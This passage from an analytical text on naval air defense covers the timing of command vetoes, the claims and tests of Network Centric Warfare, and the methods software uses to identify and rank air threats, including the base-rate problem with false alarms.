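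The missile takes 50 seconds to fly 40 km, and the aircraft covers 10 km in that time, so the destroyer must launch when the aircraft is 50 km away. The air defense commander starts to announce the engagement at 54 km, which is 20 seconds before launch.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–6 s | The air defense commander names the track and the destroyer, and states the intention to fire |
| 6–14 s | The force commander finds the track on a screen and decides whether to object |
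| 14–17 s | The force commander orders the destroyer to hold fire |
| 17–20 s | The destroyer's crew hears the order and stops the launch |

These numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic is general. The time left to decide is

t = T − a − s

where T is the time from the start of the announcement to the launch, a is how long the announcement takes, and s is how long it takes to pass on a veto and carry it out. Here t is eight seconds. That is enough if the force commander already knows that a damaged friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is coming home on that bearing. It is hopeless if the force commander has to find this out.

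If the air defense commander announced the engagement when the aircraft was at 80 km instead, T would be 150 seconds and t would be 138. That would leave time to call the ship whose radar is tracking the aircraft, or to ask the carrier which of its own aircraft are missing. But the air defense commander would have less evidence when announcing the intention to engage, and the force commander would hear about more aircraft that later turned away.

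A raid uses up this time quickly. If three aircraft arrive together and the air defense commander announces them one after another, the third announcement ends at 18 seconds. A veto could not take effect until 24 seconds, four seconds after the launch.

### When silence counts as consent

A force commander's silence on the radio can mean that the commander approves of an engagement or never heard about it. Silence amounts to consent only if the commander hears the report, understands it, has time to respond and is willing to intervene. If each of these conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, all four hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In roughly a third of engagements, then, no superior would have agreed to the subordinate's action.

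Whether the force commander has heard the subordinate's reports is the easiest condition to check, because the commander can acknowledge each one. But if the subordinate has to wait for the acknowledgment before firing, they are again asking permission, and a radio failure will prevent a shot that the ship needs to survive.

Understanding is harder to check. NATO warns subordinates that neither total silence nor constant requests for guidance will build trust, so each pair of officers has to decide how much reporting suits them. Because both officers usually see the same air picture, with the same mistakes, a veto is most useful when the force commander knows something the air defense commander doesn't, such as when friendly aircraft are due back.

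A force commander can be too willing or too reluctant to overrule a subordinate's decision to fire. Stopping a shot at a real attacker may lose a ship, and a trusted subordinate may have been watching the track for longer, so the commander might say nothing. When USS Gettysburg fired at American aircraft in 2024, no cease-fire order came. People face much the same difficulty when they supervise a machine that will fire unless they stop it.

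Other superiors intervene too much. Kikuchi cites the Americans de Angelis and Garfield, who complained in 2016 that composite warfare had become a tool for micromanagement, with headquarters staffs sending ships rudder and engine orders by chat. Civilian superiors can intervene too. According to a 1990 U.S. Naval Institute article, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger once broke off a naval engagement in the Persian Gulf. NATO advises commanders not to tighten control as soon as a subordinate makes a mistake. This is sensible advice for exercises, but it is harder to follow after a fatal mistake.

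### Radio silence, jamming and dispersed fleets

All of this depends on a working radio. An enemy can jam it, and a force may choose to stop transmitting because radio signals give away a ship's position. NATO tells commanders to assume they will fight with degraded communications or none.

Under command by negation, a ship that can't transmit can still act, but it can't report its intentions. If it is keeping radio silence, it can usually still listen, so a superior could forbid an action in advance but wouldn't know what the ship was about to do. Under heavy jamming, the ship may not be able to receive orders either. In either case, the force has to rely on mission command, whether or not it has practiced it.

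Daniel Stefanus, whom Kikuchi quotes, calls fighting while out of contact a "Dark Battle" and argues that subordinates must know their commander's permission thresholds in detail before communications fail. The U.S. Navy's *NWP 3* (2021), its doctrine for fleet warfare, makes senior commanders responsible for explaining how much risk their subordinates should accept.

Forces that have always had good communications may find delegated command difficult. In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Dale Rielage observed that naval forces under Central Command, which covers the Middle East, generally relied on tighter control and more communication than those in the Pacific. The Central Command forces had spent about 15 years in campaigns where nobody contested their radio links.

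The US Navy's plans for a war with China depend on breaking that habit. In 2015 Thomas Rowden and two other officers proposed sending groups of surface ships to hunt enemy ships independently of the carriers, so that China would have to defend against attacks from several directions. In 2018 the Navy expanded this idea into Distributed Maritime Operations, in which ships spread out to survive but fire on the same targets. In 2020 it adopted mission command as its preferred approach, partly because it expected enemies to disrupt its networks.

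Ships that are spread out need delegated command, but they must still coordinate to concentrate their fire. Suppose two ships, 300 km and 100 km from a target, want their missiles to arrive together to overwhelm its defenses. At 250 m/s, the first ship's missiles need 20 minutes and the second's less than seven, so the first ship must launch more than 13 minutes before the other. Neither captain can work out the right moment alone. Kikuchi argues that this need for coordination could push forces back towards centralized control. Alternatively, mission command may have to expand to include direct coordination between ships, which is close to what advocates of Network Centric Warfare call self-synchronization.

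The two captains could agree on an arrival time before going silent. A superior who then learns that the target is a merchant ship can stop the attack only if a message still reaches both captains in time, and the deadline for the first ship is 13 minutes earlier than for the second.

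## What Network Centric Warfare argues and how it has been tested

In the late 1990s, a group of American officers and defense analysts argued that whole forces could often coordinate without a superior if everyone shared a good picture of the battle. They called the idea Network Centric Warfare. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski usually gets the credit for the term, according to GCN's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998). He and John Garstka, who worked for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, presented the idea to naval readers in *Network Centric Warfare: Its Origins and Future* (1998). Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed it at book length in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999).

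Proponents define Network Centric Warfare as a way of operating that gains combat power by networking "sensors, decision makers, and shooters". The alternative is platform-centric warfare, in which each ship or aircraft fights mainly with what its own sensors detect. The theory also addresses who should decide, holding that if ships' crews know what their admiral knows, they can make decisions that used to be the admiral's.

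### From a network to a beaten enemy

The advocates expected a network to produce victory through a chain of causes:

1. **Networking.** The force connects its ships, aircraft and headquarters.
2. **Shared information.** Each crew receives what the others have detected.
3. **Shared awareness.** The crews understand the situation in the same way.
4. **Self-synchronization.** Units coordinate with one another from a shared picture and shared intent, without waiting for orders from above.
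5. **Speed of command.** The force turns better information into action sooner than the enemy can.
6. **Lock-out.** The enemy finds one option after another closed and gives up.

Self-synchronization is the boldest step in the argument for Network Centric Warfare. When headquarters sets the timing, units act, report, and then wait while staff prepare the next order. Advocates described this waiting as lost combat power and expected self-synchronizing units to recover it by acting continuously.

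Suppose two destroyers, A and B, are 20 miles apart and have agreed that the nearer ship will engage any attacker. A drone crosses the line between them, nine miles from A and 11 from B. If both crews see it there, A fires without anyone giving an order. But if A's tactical picture is off by two miles, A's crew may see the drone 11 miles away and nine from B. Both crews then follow the rule, but each leaves the drone to the other and nobody fires. Self-synchronization therefore requires pictures that agree, which is harder to achieve than giving each crew a fairly good one.

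In *Power to the Edge* (2003), Alberts and Richard Hayes proposed moving authority to the people at the "edge" of an organization, where it meets the outside world. In a fleet, those people are the ships' crews. They wrote that self-synchronization requires a clear understanding of the commander's intent, good shared information, competence at every level, and trust in the information, the equipment and one another. A data link can provide only the information, and the rest comes from training and from people having worked together.

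The idea of lock-out came from business. Once enough people owned VHS video recorders, film studios and shops favored VHS tapes, and the rival Betamax format could not recover. Cebrowski and Garstka thought a force with better information could similarly extend an early lead until its enemy had no useful moves left.

### Three grids and the people in them

The 1998 article divides the networked force into three grids. A sensor grid collects data from every radar, sonar and satellite. An information grid carries and processes the data, and an engagement grid directs weapons from whichever unit is best placed to fire. The Cooperative Engagement Capability, which lets one ship fire using another ship's radar measurements, is a small working example of all three.

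Advocates and critics describe the middle grid differently. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, his reply to the article, US Marine Corps colonel T. X. Hammes calls it a "command and control grid" that analyzes the data and makes the correct decisions. Alberts, Garstka and Stein deny that they want to turn the battle over to the network or even to rely more on automated tools. They want commanders to work together more easily, but they also see a place for automation and think that different kinds of decision suit different tools. They leave open which decisions a commander should keep, which is the main question for a warship.

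*An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes network-centric warfare as about human and organizational behavior. Cebrowski told GCN that very large, complex operations work best when people organize them from the bottom up, but that commanders tend to impose coordination from the top. On this view, a navy will gain little from buying the network if it keeps its old habits of command. Alberts, Garstka and Stein therefore wanted navies to develop technology, organization, training and doctrine together.

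In 1999, proponents of Network Centric Warfare described it as more a state of mind than a concrete reality and said that nobody was yet an expert on it. *Understanding Information Age Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and colleagues, 2001) still called its model of how information, awareness and coordination affect one another "highly immature".

### Metcalfe's law

To explain why networks should be so powerful, Cebrowski and Garstka borrowed a rule of thumb from the computer industry. Metcalfe's law holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. The reasoning is simple. Each of N members can send to N − 1 others, so the number of possible one-way connections is

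N(N − 1)

Ten ships have 90 possible connections and 20 ships have 380. Doubling the fleet more than quadruples the connections.

The argument is weakest where it infers a network's value from its number of connections. Suppose that only one of ten ships can detect an incoming missile. Its nine outgoing connections carry the warning, and the other 81 connections provide no new information about the missile. If the other ships relay the warning, crews may hear it several times and mistake it for several sightings. Some later writers have argued that a network's value grows more slowly, in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of members. By that estimate, going from ten ships to 20 makes the network about 2.6 times as valuable.

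Hammes answered Metcalfe's law with a law of his own. He suspected that a system's complexity grows with the cube of the number of its members, and that reliability falls as complexity rises. He offered no measurements, so his law is best read as a warning. The demand on a crew's attention is easier to calculate. The table below is based on every ship sending one short message a minute to every other ship.

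| Ships | Possible connections | Complexity, if Hammes is right (10 ships = 1) | Messages reaching each crew per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 380 | 8 | 19 |
| 40 | 1,560 | 64 | 39 |

An operator who needs five seconds to read and understand a message can handle 12 a minute, which is enough to keep up in a force of ten ships but means falling steadily behind in a force of 20. Tactical data links reduce this load by merging the messages into one picture.

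### Is war like business?

Hammes thought the business analogy was fundamentally flawed because a firm that is losing money leaves the market, whereas nations in the First World War fought on for two years after the stalemate of 1916, although no political gain could have made up for the losses. He also asked how anyone could lock out a suicide bomber who was willing to die to kill one person.

Alberts, Garstka and Stein agreed that war is not business and called it a dangerous oversimplification to assume that whatever suits a company suits the military. They treated business cases as a source of ideas to test, and pointed out that armies, like companies, had gained from new technologies such as radar only after reorganizing to use them. This is a good defense of learning from business in general, but it gives little support to lock-out, which depends on the enemy behaving like a firm that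 knows when it has lost.

### Enemies who hide or change the subject

Hammes argued that defeating any one of the three grids would bring down the whole system, so an enemy could also attack the weakest one. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali fighters mixed with the civilian population, and American sensors could not see inside buildings or tell fighters from bystanders. The Somalis knew where the Americans were based and how they would react if a helicopter was shot down. Hammes counted 19 American dead and concluded that the side with the simpler technology had the better information. He thought that Saddam Hussein, during the 1998 crisis over weapons inspections in Iraq, dispersed his forces and moved the contest to the United Nations, and so avoided a fight he would have lost.

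Alberts, Garstka and Stein had a partial answer. They conceded that American sensors were not designed for such operations and that the concept needed better ones to fulfill its full promise. Even so, they thought units that shared an understanding of what they did and did not know would do better than units in "isolated ignorance". They also wrote that nobody knew whether networks make a force more vulnerable, because that depended on how the military built and used them.

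Hammes took his main examples from land. Sensors work better over the open sea, where an aircraft has no buildings to hide among. But an enemy at sea can blend in too, because a fishing boat reporting a warship's position looks much like any other fishing boat, however many ships are tracking it.

### Faster decisions, or more time to decide

Speed is the part of the theory that most directly affects oversight. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare* (1999), the strategist Thomas Barnett worried that emphasizing speed of command would push forces into shooting first and asking questions later. Hammes doubted that speed would bring victory. Israel's forces could react faster than their opponents in Lebanon in 1982 and during the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, but those opponents prolonged each conflict until Israel lost the political will to continue.

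Alberts, Garstka and Stein replied that a network lets commanders go faster when speed is useful and does not force them to when it isn't. They accepted that speed would sometimes be irrelevant or harmful.

A crew can use the time saved by a shorter decision cycle either to fire more often or to check what it is firing at. Suppose a ship can engage an attacking missile for 60 seconds and needs 30 seconds to decide, fire and see the result. It gets two attempts. If each has a 70% chance of success, the ship stops the missile 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). Cutting the cycle to 15 seconds allows four attempts and raises this to about 99%. National Academies analysts describe this gain when they write that shorter cycles create more opportunities to engage and so destroy more targets. But the crew could instead use the 30 seconds saved to check what the contact is, and still have time for two attempts.

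A crew facing a confirmed missile should take the extra shots, but for an unidentified aircraft the extra checking may be worth more. In peacetime or a tense standoff, however, a commander who receives convincing information early may feel able to act on it early. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) observes that fast and accurate information may change how commanders apply the rules of engagement, for example by contributing to a decision to attack first in a mainly defensive situation.

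### The admiral can see the picture too

Barnett also feared that a common picture would overload the people looking at it. Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, argued that sharing the picture over networks tempts senior commanders to interfere in tactical decisions that their subordinates should make. The complaint about headquarters staffs sending ships rudder orders by chat describes this kind of interference.

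Advocates reply that this misuses the network. In their theory, a superior sets out the purpose of an operation and lets units with a shared picture work out the rest. Cebrowski himself remarked that commanders tend to coordinate from the top, which suggests how hard that will be. The link lets a destroyer captain and an admiral see what the other sees, but it does not determine which of them will act on it. An admiral who has held back may also find it harder to explain afterwards why they watched a mistake happen on a screen and did nothing.

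In the example of the two destroyers, a superior with an accurate picture of the situation could have noticed that nobody was engaging the drone. Command by negation keeps a superior in place to catch such problems. Under pure self-synchronization, nobody has that role, so a mistake that two crews share may go uncorrected.

### Air combat with and without Link 16

The best-known numerical evidence for the theory comes from fighter aircraft. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15s that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16. Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties. The F-15s, on the Blue side, flew in groups of two to eight against equal or larger Red groups of up to 16 aircraft. An AWACS radar aircraft directed the F-15s in every case. Red pilots had voice radio throughout.

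| | Red aircraft "destroyed" per Blue loss, voice only | The same, with Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

In the daytime fights, Blue lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 it destroyed when it had only voice radio, and about 12 when it had Link 16. The improvement was almost identical at night. The Air Force reported these results in 1997, before Cebrowski and Garstka's article appeared, so they did not come from the theory's advocates.

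The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation paid the research organization RAND to find out why Link 16 had helped so much in the exercise, which led to *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues, 2005). Cebrowski directed that office, Garstka monitored the project, and one of the four researchers, David Signori, had written the 2001 book with Alberts and Garstka. RAND had the work peer-reviewed, but people with a stake in the theory were closely involved in testing it.

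Gonzales and colleagues analyzed the opening of a typical fight in which four Blue fighters and the AWACS faced four Red fighters, making nine aircraft to track. Only one person can speak on a voice channel at a time, and even with a special code, speakers can pass on only about three track updates every ten seconds. A fighter moves so far in ten seconds that the researchers treated older reports as nearly useless, so a pilot who relies on voice is always missing part of the picture. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry an accurate track, and displays the tracks on a screen.

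The researchers then gave each part of the chain a score between zero and one.

| Part of the chain | Voice only | With Link 16 | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from each aircraft's own sensors | 0.28 | 0.28 | Sensor coverage in the typical fight |
| Information each pilot has | 0.40 | 0.91 | Capacity of the two networks |
| Pilots' awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | Calculated from the information score |
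| Pilots' decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | Whether awareness was good enough for four tactics |
| Success in combat | 0.38 | 1.00 | Kill ratios from the exercise, with the best set to 1 |

The exercise measured only the last row of the table, although the table seems to cover every step of the theory. For awareness, the researchers gave a track full marks if it was less than a second old and a quarter of the marks for position and speed if it was between one and ten seconds old. They then added an allowance for what a pilot might remember. A pilot looking at the wrong part of the screen would get the same score as one who had noticed everything.

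The decision score is even further from an observation. Gonzales and colleagues had no data on what the pilots decided. They interviewed two pilots formally, talked to four others, and drew up a list of tactics that Link 16 made easier:

- Pilots could pick targets faster and fit in more engagements before running low on fuel.
- The wingman, who normally guards the leader, could attack as well.
- A fighter could turn towards an enemy early, using another aircraft's radar, and arrive in a better position.
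- One fighter could chase an enemy towards others that were waiting with their radars off.

They gave Link 16 a perfect score because it provided enough information for all four. The score therefore measures what pilots had enough information to do, and the researchers acknowledged that it relied on subjective accounts. They also could not separate the effect of the network from that of the new tactics.

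The interviews are still some evidence against the fear of overload, because pilots with Link 16 received far more data and had less work to do. With voice radio, they had to listen to a stream of reports, turn each one into a position and a speed, and keep updating the result in their heads. With Link 16, they could look at the screen and spend the time they saved deciding what to do. The ambush is also a convincing example of self-synchronization, since a pilot lying in wait can see the chase coming without anyone describing it.

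Much less carries over to a warship's crew deciding whether an aircraft is hostile. The typical fight contained five Blue aircraft, four Red ones and no airliners. Kill ratios compare enemy losses with friendly ones, so they can't show whether a better picture would stop someone from firing at a civilian aircraft. A fighter pilot looks at the screen, decides and fires alone, while on a ship several watchstanders share that work, and what one knows may not reach the others.

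### What the Navy could measure

The Navy had no comparable set of results. National Academies experts found in 2000 that the Navy was often a leader in network-like operations such as air defense and antisubmarine warfare, but lacked ways to measure success in most of the missions it envisioned. They recommended measures tied directly to mission outcomes.

The Navy assumed that networks would let commanders concentrate the effects of weapons from great distances, and RAND's *Measures of Effectiveness for the Information-Age Navy* set out a framework for calculating how information systems affect the result of a battle. Such a framework can help the Navy choose between two systems by showing whether faster or more accurate reports should lead to more successful engagements. Researchers would still have to observe officers to learn whether they use the reports in the way assumed in the calculation.

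*The Impact of Network Performance on Warfighter Effectiveness* (Porche and Wilson, 2006) divides the effect of a network into sensing, communication and cognition, in which people or machines interpret the data and react to it. Engineers can measure the first two with instruments, as they did in the Mountain Top tests, but the third is harder to measure because it depends partly on how people behave.

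Advocates also pointed to real wars. In the foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski described recent progress in Afghanistan and Iraq as "most encouraging". American forces had defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003. But it is hard to tell how much the network contributed, because the United States also had better aircraft, weapons and training, and nobody fought the same campaign without the network. The later fighting counts against lock-out, because opponents in both countries turned to roadside bombs and ambushes and fought on for years, much as Hammes had predicted an overmatched enemy would.

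The evidence is therefore much stronger for claims about sharing information than for claims about what people do with it. Link 16 gave pilots more tracks, and pilots who had it won more of their practice fights. Pilots' accounts of small engagements offer some support for self-synchronization, but there is little public evidence that a dispersed fleet can do it while an enemy is jamming its radios.

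### From FORCEnet to Project Overmatch

The term Network Centric Warfare went out of fashion sooner than the idea did. In 2002 the US Navy adopted its own version, FORCEnet. *Transforming the Navy* (Dombrowski and Ross, 2003) discusses FORCEnet as part of the service's wider plans for change. About a decade after the concept's peak, World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* linked it to expensive programs such as the Littoral Combat Ship and the DDG-1000 destroyer, and described its promise to remove the fog of war as a persistent temptation.

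Joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, revives the ideas of Network Centric Warfare. The three functions in its 2022 strategy, "sense, make sense, and act", closely match the sensor, information and engagement grids of 1998. The Navy's contribution is Project Overmatch, which Admiral Michael Gilday, then chief of naval operations, ordered in October 2020 to build the networks, data tools and software that a dispersed fleet would need to concentrate its fire.

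The newer plans differ from the old theory in two ways that affect the crew. They assume that an enemy will attack the network, so ships must be able to switch between radio links and keep operating when some fail. They also rely on artificial intelligence to help interpret the data. Alberts, Garstka and Stein expected commanders to do most of this interpretation by talking to one another over a shared picture. When software does more of it, a crew may receive a ranked list of threats along with the tracks, and has to judge whether the ranking is right.

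## How software identifies and ranks threats

Software that identifies aircraft and ranks threats uses much the same evidence as a watchstander does. This includes each track's position, speed, height and heading, any IFF replies, and radar signals from the aircraft. The software can also store maps of airways and borders, and the crew can add intelligence, such as a report that enemy bombers have taken off.

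This evidence helps to answer three questions:

- What is the object?
- What does it intend to do?
- How soon could it do harm?

Hammond (2017) similarly divides threat into capability, intent and proximity in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's defense research agency. Sensors can measure proximity, and a crew that knows an aircraft's type can work out much of its capability. Hammond considers intent the hardest to assess because it is largely subjective and depends on the aircraft's behavior, the location and the political climate.

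A crew may be certain that a track is an enemy patrol aircraft without knowing whether it will attack. Combat systems tend to blur this distinction between identity and intent. Lee and colleagues explain that the identity a crew gives a track rests on "probable intent". If an aircraft flies towards a ship without giving the expected IFF reply, the crew may label it hostile even though nobody knows what it is. A captain who later sees the hostile symbol could easily assume that someone has recognized an enemy aircraft.

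### How soon a track could do harm

Time is the easiest part to calculate. Let r be the aircraft's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship. If neither changes course or speed, the aircraft will be closest after

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

The dot product r·v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. If an aircraft is 40 km east and 5 km north of a destroyer and is moving west at 0.25 km/s, then r is (40, 5) and v is (−0.25, 0).

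r·v = 40 × (−0.25) + 5 × 0 = −10

|v|² = 0.25² = 0.0625

t = 10 / 0.0625 = 160 seconds

By then the aircraft will have flown 40 km west and will be 5 km north of the ship. A negative t would mean the aircraft had already passed its closest point and was flying away.

Hammond adds the time the aircraft would need to reach the ship if it turned sharply towards the ship at its closest point, here another 20 seconds. He calls the total, 180 seconds, the "time before hit". It gives software a simple way to rank several tracks, but harm could come sooner. If the aircraft turned by about seven degrees now, it would be over the ship in 161 seconds. If it fired a missile now, the missile would arrive in about 134 seconds at 300 m/s, or 45 seconds at 900 m/s. The crew therefore needs some idea of what the aircraft is carrying before relying on the calculation.

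The ranking also depends on which ship is at risk. The same aircraft is heading directly for a carrier at (−20, 5), 20 km west and 5 km north of the destroyer, and will reach it in 240 seconds. Lee and colleagues describe a prototype, first tried aboard the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, that could rank threats to every friendly unit on the data link or only to selected ones. Leaving a ship out of the selection could lower its attacker's rank.

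### Why an airliner can outrank an attacker

The aircraft in this example is flying at about 486 knots, an ordinary cruising speed for an airliner. Suppose a simple program gives each track points for suspicious features and ranks tracks by their totals. The points are invented, but the features are typical.

| Feature | Points | Airliner flying around a storm | Attacker posing as an airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
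| Will pass within 10 km of the ship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Faster than 450 knots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No encrypted IFF reply | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No civil IFF reply | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside an airway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire control radar switched on | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **5** |

The program ranks the airliner as the greater threat. No set of positive points could put the attacker first, because the airliner scores at least as high in every row. To tell the two apart, the crew needs other evidence, such as a flight plan, a radio reply, or each aircraft's takeoff location.

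*Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher for the US Navy, summarized studies of sailors who had worked in air defense aboard Aegis ships. The sailors used 18 kinds of evidence, but typically six to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important, in order, were where the aircraft came from, its IFF replies, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an airway, and its radar signals. Speed and distance from the ship were not among the top six.

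The sailors also judged each aircraft against what they expected of its type. If they thought a track was an airliner, they checked whether it was behaving like one. The more closely it did, the lower they rated the threat. This method can clear an airliner that a points system would flag. But the researchers found no sign that sailors reconsidered an aircraft's type when the evidence conflicted with it. They kept their first assumption and sometimes offered an explanation for whatever didn't fit.

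### Automatic identification aboard USS Forrestal

A ship's radar may hold 100 to 300 tracks at once, most of them commercial aircraft, and an operator identifying them by hand has to keep checking each one for changes. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Automatic Identification System to do this checking, and first installed it in the carrier USS Forrestal. The system stored the borders of every country and the world's commercial airways, and the crew wrote doctrine statements that specified how it should label tracks.

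The system gave each track one of the six labels that ships share over the data link, from friend to hostile. It tried the rules in a ranked order, and moved down to the next rule if a track did not meet the one above. A crew might have written a list like this:

1. On a return route for the carrier's own aircraft, at the agreed height and speed: unknown assumed friend.
2. In an airway and answering with a civil code: unknown evaluated.
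3. In the threat sector, due to pass within 10 miles, and giving no encrypted IFF reply: unknown assumed enemy.
4. Anything else: unknown pending.

An airliner whose airway crosses the threat sector meets both rule 2 and rule 3, as does an attacker posing as an airliner. The system labels both under rule 2 because that rule comes first. If the crew swapped the two rules, the system would label both as assumed enemies. The order therefore reflects whether the crew would rather risk mistaking an airliner for an enemy or failing to identify a disguised attacker.

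The designers also had to allow for measurement errors. If a rule applied above exactly 500 knots, an aircraft flying at about that speed might change its label every few seconds. In Lee and colleagues' example, the system treats a track as faster than 500 knots only after it exceeds 520, and then as slower again only after it falls below 480. The margins varied with the track's distance and heading, and the system used similar margins around borders and airways. This keeps labels steady, but two aircraft at 486 knots can get different labels if one has just slowed from 530 and the other has sped up from 450.

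Operators could override any label. This mattered because an operator might be talking to a pilot by radio and have information that the software lacked.

Forrestal's tactical action officer tested the system off the east coast of Florida. Five aircraft were to approach the ship in ways that the rules defined as hostile, among ordinary traffic that included airliners. Near the end, the display showed five tracks in the threat sector, four labeled hostile and one unknown. A display from about three and a half minutes later showed that the unknown track was an airliner and that the fifth attacker had arrived late. The system had labeled every aircraft correctly, though it had appeared to miss an attacker. Lee and colleagues point out that a person might well have been confused at that moment.

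The result is good evidence that the software could apply its rules accurately in mixed traffic. It is much weaker evidence that the rules would catch a real attacker, because the test aircraft were supposed to match the behavior described in the rules and none was posing as an airliner. The account also comes from the system's developers and describes a single test. The Navy was impressed enough to order ten more systems, so that every carrier could have one.

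### Rules, fuzzy logic, probabilities and neural networks

Rules are easy to explain because a crew can see which rule a track has met. Hammond objects that rules force uncertain sensor data into yes-or-no answers, which can lead to mistakes. Liebhaber and Feher describe a more flexible rule-based program modeled on how the sailors worked. It starts with a typical threat rating for the type of aircraft and adjusts it. Near a coast, for instance, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program checks the six most important kinds of evidence first and goes on to others only if something is unexpected.

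The researchers compared the program's ratings with those of 17 experienced sailors. The correlation was 0.708, so the program's ratings could account for about half of the variation in the sailors' ratings. The program differed from the sailors no more than they differed from one another. This shows that it could imitate experienced people reasonably well, but the comparison did not measure how often either was right about a real attack.

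**Fuzzy logic** replaces sharp thresholds with degrees. A program might treat 400 knots as not fast at all, 500 as completely fast, and 486 as fast to a degree of 0.86. If it also treats a closest approach of 5 km as near to a degree of 0.75, the rule "fast and near means high threat" applies to a degree of 0.75, the lower of the two. *A Target Threat Assessment Method for Application in Air Defense* (Nguyen, Phung and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fuzzy model for command systems that must assess threats in real time.

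A small speed change no longer causes a sudden jump in the ranking, but the number of rules can become very large. With three categories for each input and a rule for every combination, five inputs need 243 rules and ten need 59,049. Mei notes in *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* that people commonly interpret a fuzzy degree as a kind of probability. But the 0.75 here describes how well the aircraft fits the words "fast and near", not the chance that it will attack, and an airliner could fit those words just as well.

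**Bayesian networks** calculate probabilities. People specify how likely each possibility is, given the others, and the software combines these figures and updates them as evidence arrives. Hammond gives an example with two factors, whether the target is capable of an attack and whether it has hostile intent. He assumes a 90% chance that the target is capable, and a 70% chance of hostile intent if it is capable or 20% if it isn't.

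| Capable? | Hostile intent? | Chance of this combination | Chance that it is a threat | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.630 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.661** |

The target has a 66% chance of being a threat. An officer can trace where that figure came from and see how much it depends on the assumptions. If 10% of capable targets had hostile intent, instead of 70%, the probability would fall to about 18%.

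A Bayesian network can also hide a lack of evidence, because a 50% chance of attack might mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Hammond prefers an evidential network, which can leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70% to 90% chance that an aircraft with its fire control radar on will release a weapon. The network assigns 0.7 to release, 0.1 to no release, and 0.2 to "don't know". To rank threats, however, the software has to turn these values into one number, usually by splitting the uncommitted part evenly. In this case the result is 80%, which hides the officer's doubt unless the display also shows the range.

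Hammond's prototype adds a score for an aircraft's behavior to a score for the area it is in. The behavior score runs from zero to five, and the area score is zero in peace, one in a hostile area and two in war. Being in a war zone therefore raises an aircraft's score by two, as much as switching on a fire control radar in preparation for aiming a weapon.

**Neural networks** learn a scoring formula from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Examples are hard to find because navies have few records of real attacks and keep most of them secret. For *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) collected 223 targets from 56 earlier studies and described each by 26 features, for a total of 5,798 values. The studies supplied only 1,552 of these, so they estimated the other 4,246, or 73%, mostly from similar targets.

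The model weights each feature by how often the earlier studies had used it. Distance appeared in 49 studies and got 13% of the weight, while intent appeared in eight and got 2%. These weights reflect what researchers have found convenient to include, which may differ from what best predicts an attack. They also differ from the priorities of the Aegis sailors, who put an aircraft's origin and IFF replies ahead of its speed and distance. The model also raises the threat score when information is missing, so that crews don't overlook targets they know little about, but this could push an airliner up the list.

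The network's scores had a correlation above 0.95 with the scores the researchers wanted it to reproduce. The scores it was meant to reproduce came from published threat scores and weighted features, not from records of which aircraft had attacked. The high correlation therefore shows that the network learned the scoring system well, including any errors in it. Even experts may not agree on the right answers. When the researchers asked 38 of them to rank 20 types of target, the rankings varied widely.

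| Method | What people supply | What a crew can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Conditions, thresholds and an order | Which rule a track met | Nobody foresaw the situation, or the data is too uncertain for a yes or no |
| Fuzzy logic | Categories such as "fast", and rules that combine them | How strongly each rule applied | There are too many rules, or people mistake the score for a probability |
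| Bayesian network | Probabilities linking the evidence to a threat | How each piece of evidence changed the result | The probabilities are guesses, or ignorance looks like even odds |
| Neural network | Examples with known scores | The inputs and the score, but not a simple reason | The examples are wrong, or the aircraft is unlike any of them |

Whatever the method, crews may object to a bare number. Air defense officers told Liebhaber and Feher that a numerical threat rating implied more precision than such a subjective judgment could have. The researchers recommended showing "high", "medium" or "low", with a list of the evidence. The list would let an officer notice, for example, when a high rating rests mainly on a missing IFF reply.

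### One hostile track in 100,000

Even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Lee and colleagues suggest that in tense but peaceful conditions, where most traffic is commercial, perhaps only one track in 100,000 is hostile. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Over ten million tracks, it would catch about 99 of the 100 hostile ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

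| | Hostile | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Tracks it flags | 99 | About 10,000 |

Of roughly 10,100 alarms, only 99 are real, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. The general formula is

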